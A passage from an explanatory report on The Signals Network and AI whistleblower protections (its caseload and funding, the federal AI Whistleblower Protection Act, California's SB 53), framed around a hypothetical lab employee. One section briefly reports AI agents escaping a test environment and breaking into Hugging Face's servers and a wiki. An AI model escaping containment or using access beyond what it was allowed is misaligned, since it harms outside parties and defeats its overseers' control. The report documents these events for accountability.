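His advice suits someone who has lost a job or can show that a company misled investors. Lawyers who work on contingency judge a claim partly by whether it is likely to pay, so their replies would tell that person a lot. Ruth has no lost wages and no clear violation, so fifteen refusals would not tell her whether the release was dangerous or whether she should report it. She would also have described her situation to fifteen firms, some of which might work for AI companies. AIWI's approach suits her better for now. If the lab retaliates, she may have a claim for damages, and writing to many lawyers would make more sense.

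AIWI assumes that an organisation will tell Ruth if her case is a poor fit, but TSN acknowledges in *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* (2026) that it can't respond to everyone who reaches out. If she hears nothing after, say, a week, she could write to the next organisation.

### How many people TSN supports

Requests to TSN have grown much faster than the number of people it supports. The 2023 figures below come from TSN's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), the 2024 figures from its *2024 in review*, and the 2025 figures from the impact report.

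| Year | Requests | People supported | Supported per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44 |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26 |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14 |

Requests kept rising in 2026. TSN counted 220 in the first three months, according to its *This is a wake up call* (2026), and about 420 in six months, according to its *TSN Blog*. The six-month figure is nearly three times the total for all of 2024.

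TSN seems to have had little room for new cases by late 2025, presumably because its staff were still busy with earlier ones. It had supported 56 people by the middle of the year. In the second half it received 307 more requests but began supporting only 23 more people. In slides for a journalism conference, Halgand-Mishra (2025) gave totals of 443 requests and 77 people supported. By the end of December TSN had received another 113 requests and supported two more people.

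Even so, 14% is not an AI employee's chance of getting help. TSN publishes the sectors of the people it supports but not of everyone who asks, so outsiders can't work out how many AI insiders it turned away. Some people may have asked for help TSN doesn't offer, or changed their minds. Much of the growth in requests may also be unrelated to AI companies. Rastello (2026), in *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, mentions more US government workers asking for help. "Supported" can mean anything from a safe house to a lawyer or therapist referral. An engineer with first-hand knowledge of a dangerous release may well have better odds than the average applicant, since TSN lists AI among its fields, but this is a guess.

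Tech workers made up 35% of TSN's clients in 2024, or about 14 people. In 2025, "tech and tech-AI" made up 11% of cases, according to The Signals Network's *2025 in focus*, or about 9 people. TSN seems to have helped fewer tech workers even though it helped twice as many people overall, unless it changed how it counts them. Government cases, at 26%, may have taken up staff time, or some tech workers may have gone to Psst.org instead.

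The number of those nine people who worked on AI is unknown, because 78 of the 79 people TSN supported in 2025 stayed anonymous. The exception was Victoria Flores, a former commander at the Riverside County Sheriff's Office in California, who sued the sheriff in July 2025, alleging retaliation for raising concerns about wrongful deaths and excessive force against inmates. TSN helped her set up secure communications, understand how to disclose safely and prepare for publicity, while an outside attorney, Paul Hoffman, represented her in the lawsuit. USA Today ran her story that September.

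An AI case might work in much the same way, but no public source identifies a client from a frontier lab. The clients The Signals Network (TSN) names include Anika Collier Navaroli of Twitter and Joshua Farinella of the shrimp industry. TSN may have had clients from frontier labs, since a current employee would have good reason to stay anonymous. But without a public example, outsiders can't judge how well it handles a case that depends on technical evidence about a model.

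### What TSN can afford

TSN budgeted $105,000 for its protection programme for July 2025 to June 2026, out of total spending of $738,000. Most of the rest was for staff and consultants, some of whom presumably work on cases. AIWI estimates the legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000. The programme's budget would pay for five cases at the low end of that range or about half of one at the high end. Divided equally among 79 people, it would be about $1,300 each.

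TSN therefore depends heavily on lawyers who work for free. In 2024 it found pro bono support for more than 70% of its clients. Its own money is most useful for smaller costs such as therapy or a few weeks' rent. An employee facing years of litigation against a frontier lab would probably need a lawyer working pro bono or on contingency, or a grant from LASST.

This modest fund was almost empty in April 2025, and TSN considered cutting it, along with its programme and team, before donors responded to an appeal. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc* show that TSN spent more than it took in, by $673,000 in the year to June 2024 and about $243,000 in the year to June 2025. These deficits may look worse than they are, because they followed a $1.3 million surplus and nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, TSN's net assets fell from about $1.5 million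 to $571,000 in two years. Its budget for the following year was about a quarter less than it had just spent, although requests were still rising.

### Who funds TSN

Donations and grants made up 99% of TSN's revenue in the year to June 2025. The MacArthur Foundation awarded it $100,000 in 2023 and $300,000 over two years in 2024, both for general support, according to the foundation's grant page, *The Signals Network*. Cause IQ lists grants of $555,386 from the Knight Foundation and $166,000 from the Open Society Foundation. In its impact report, TSN thanks MacArthur and Knight, along with the New York Times and the UpMobility, Fred and Tides foundations.

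It also thanks the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The size and purpose of FLI's grant are unknown. FLI's *2025 Grants* covers only some of that year's awards, and none of the projects it describes resembles TSN's work. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a separate programme, has no similar project either. Its grants include one for work to prevent superintelligence.

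This may matter to a frontier-lab employee because, if a dispute became public, the company could try to portray a whistleblower with TSN's backing as part of a campaign against AI. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the New York Times, which sued it over copyright in 2023. There is no public sign that either funder influences which cases TSN takes. Ruth could ask at her first consultation whether any donor has set money aside for AI cases. Such money might also improve her chances of getting funding.

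## The laws and company policies The Signals Network wants changed

Ruth's lawyer can only work with existing law, whoever pays the bill. TSN wants that law changed, but its own writing on how it should change consists of one paper on tech companies and a few short posts. Otherwise, it signs letters and joins campaigns with other groups.

The Signals Network (TSN) published *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* in February 2024, three months before the row over OpenAI's exit agreements. (The Whistleblowing International Network hosts the paper, but it carries only TSN's name.) TSN argued that tech companies use trade secrecy, NDAs and lawsuits to keep information from regulators, so most of the big revelations about them have come from their own staff. It made four demands. Three are for things TSN itself provides: free legal advice, practical support,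 and help in reaching the press and politicians. The fourth is for stronger law, including limits on NDAs, protection for people who go to the media, and internal reporting channels free of conflicts of interest.

TSN took its later positions alongside others. In June 2025 it was one of 22 groups, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, that wrote to a Senate committee chairman in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That summer it backed Publish Your Policies, AIWI's campaign to make AI companies' whistleblowing rules public. In December 2025 it signed a letter against a federal override of state AI laws. TSN's posts on the bill and the December letter, *TSN Supports Bipartisan Legislation to Protect AI Whistleblowers* and *Standing Up for State AI Protections and Whistleblowers*, are a few paragraphs each and suggest no amendments.

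### The federal bill

Under the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for making a protected report. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
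- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

They could go to a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with the power to act.

Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill is stricter because the person must "reasonably" believe the conduct is a violation or a security lapse. Someone who made a sensible mistake would pass this test, but a far-fetched fear would fail it even if it were sincere.

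The bill doesn't clearly cover Ruth's report. She knows the company skipped a test of whether its model would help with biological weapons, but because nobody ran the test, she has no result showing that the model is dangerous. Luskin wants the bill to also protect reports that a company broke its own safety protocols, which is what Ruth saw.

No contract could waive these rights, not even an agreement to settle disputes in arbitration (a private hearing) instead of in court. So Ruth's NDA could not stop her from making a protected report to a regulator, though it could still stop her from telling a journalist.

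If the company fired her, she would complain to the Labor Department, and if it had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the firing. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal fees. That might persuade a lawyer to take her case on contingency. But the bill offers no reward for the report itself, so it would not help her pay for advice before the company retaliates.

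The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action since 15 May 2025, when Grassley introduced the bill and it was referred to a Senate committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The defence bill was still before Congress in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent the armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment.

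### What California already protects

Ruth does have one newer protection. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for such a danger at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. The law also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53.

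This may solve the problem Ruth has had since she found the empty folder. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company promised in its framework to run a biological weapons test before each release, it may well have broken the law by skipping the test, and Ruth can now name that law. If the test appears only on an internal checklist, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the release created a catastrophic risk.

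SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Ruth tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she should qualify. A contractor would not, and a product manager who found the same empty folder probably would not either. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. "Illusion" seems too strong for someone in Ruth's job, but it is a fair warning to most of her colleagues, who would have to rely on California's general law.

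### The letter on state AI laws

A federal override could remove Ruth's protection under SB 53. Ten organisations, led by the National Whistleblower Center and including TSN, made this argument to congressional leaders in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which Daniel Kokotajlo and Lawrence Lessig also signed. Their main point is that whistleblower protection depends on the laws whose violations employees report. If Congress cancels a state's AI rules, employees keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They would also lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

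The signatories exaggerate when they warn that an override would remove all these protections. Someone who reported fraud or a breach of federal law would keep whatever protection they have now, and an override could be written to leave whistleblower provisions in place. The warning is accurate for Ruth, though, because her strongest argument depends on the framework rules in SB 53.

The letter supports the federal whistleblower bill but rejects any deal that trades it for an override of state AI laws. Such a deal was plausible. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill's House version with Ted Lieu, had also led a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bullock and Arnold. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that measure. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft with a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan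 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Whether regulation fails without insiders

In its 2024 paper, TSN argued that accountability is impossible without whistleblowers, and Jennifer Gibson later called AI regulation doomed unless it protects them. Events at OpenAI in 2026 give this view some support. In July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, but the executives ignored them, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who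 warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its security that summer, the company did not mention the warnings in its reply, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats, reported in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

But outsiders exposed some of what went wrong. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI. A ban on retaliation also would not have made the executives listen. It could have helped only if the two employees had then gone to a government agency and the agency had acted.

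TSN's claim is easier to defend in a weaker form, that regulators learn much less without insiders. The SEC can demand documents from the companies it regulates, yet it has still awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin credits whistleblower tips with about 70% of the civil fraud money the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023. But those tips came through programmes that can pay for information, so a bill that only forbids retaliation may produce fewer.

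### Trade secrets and the press

According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could leak. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor, but they reply that the federal bill protects reports of danger only if made to the government or to someone inside the company. SB 53 has similar limits. Anthropic openly supported it, and no individual AI company overtly opposed it, according to Transformer.

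This answers the companies' objection well, but only because the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press. TSN began as a service for journalists' sources, and its 2024 paper asked for strong protection for people who go to the media. TSN didn't mention this gap when it endorsed the bill. Supporting the bill is reasonable, since a law that also protected leaks to reporters would face much more resistance. Still, the bill would have done little for TSN clients such as Mark MacGann, who took his documents to a newspaper.

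### Gaps in the bill

AIWI also supports the bill, but has examined it more closely than TSN has in public. In July 2026 it published an analysis with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), begins with outside evaluators, the researchers at independent organisations who test models before release. The bill would not protect an evaluator who reported that a lab had published only its flattering results, because the lab doesn't employ or pay that person. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

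They also want the bill to protect reports about breaches of state AI law. Without this change, a product manager who reported a breach of SB 53 might get no protection from either law. A third amendment would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". As the bill stands, Ruth's company could run the missing test a month late and argue that it had responded appropriately.

Gitau and colleagues also want the law to address the unvested equity and work visas that employees at frontier labs could lose along with their jobs. Courts might not count unvested shares as back pay. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half in equity. An employee on a work visa who loses their job could also lose the right to stay in the country.

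They would also presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company could show another reason. This might matter in cases like one from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company can prove which account is right.

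Finally, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. These conditions resemble the Irish rules in TSN's guide. The table shows how SB 53 and the federal bill, as Grassley introduced it, would treat some typical reports, leaving aside other laws.

| Report | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
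| A safety tester tells a federal agency about a catastrophic danger | Protected | Protected, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| A product manager or contractor does the same | Probably not protected | Protected, on the same condition |
| A safety tester reports a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general | Protected | Not protected, unless it also involves a federal violation or a serious danger |
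| An outside evaluator reports a lab to a regulator | Not protected | Probably not protected against the lab |
| An employee tells a journalist or an outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected |

### What companies have published

The Publish Your Policies campaign asks companies to act, so it doesn't depend on Congress. AIWI announced it in *AI Companies* at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill in 2025, with the support of more than 30 organisations and experts. At a minimum, AIWI demands that companies publish their full whistleblowing policies, including who can report, to whom, and how the company investigates. It would also like them to regularly publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. At the launch, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not.

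In late 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer, and AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed that no scandal had forced it to. OpenAI revised its own policy in January 2026 to cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The Information thought that OpenAI had outdone Anthropic and that other companies might feel pressure to follow.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused, because Anthropic acted after the campaign began but also just after SB 53 became law. Publishing a policy doesn't by itself make the reporting channel trustworthy. Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. TSN had objected to this kind of conflict of interest in its paper.

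Koch told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### The October 2026 dismissals

News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

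The three researchers dispute this and say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. In their joint letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Scorah and Turner, 2026), Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

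Outsiders can't yet tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, but the legal position is clearer. Charlie Bullock, co-author of the analysis of the federal bill, wrote that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The federal bill would not change this, since METR is neither a regulator nor part of OpenAI. AIWI's amendment for outside evaluators would protect METR's staff, but not an OpenAI employee who talks to them. The researchers might have a claim under SB 53 if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising serious dangers internally.

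The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and gave it until 13 November to answer. Their letter also says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with a researcher at another safety organisation. This matters to Ruth because TSN's US guide recommends Signal. The app protects messages on their way between phones, but not from an employer who gets to look at the phone, and the disappearing messages may themselves have made OpenAI suspicious.

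TSN does not seem to have commented publicly on the dismissals. It may be advising someone involved, which would be a good reason to stay quiet, or it may have had nothing to add.
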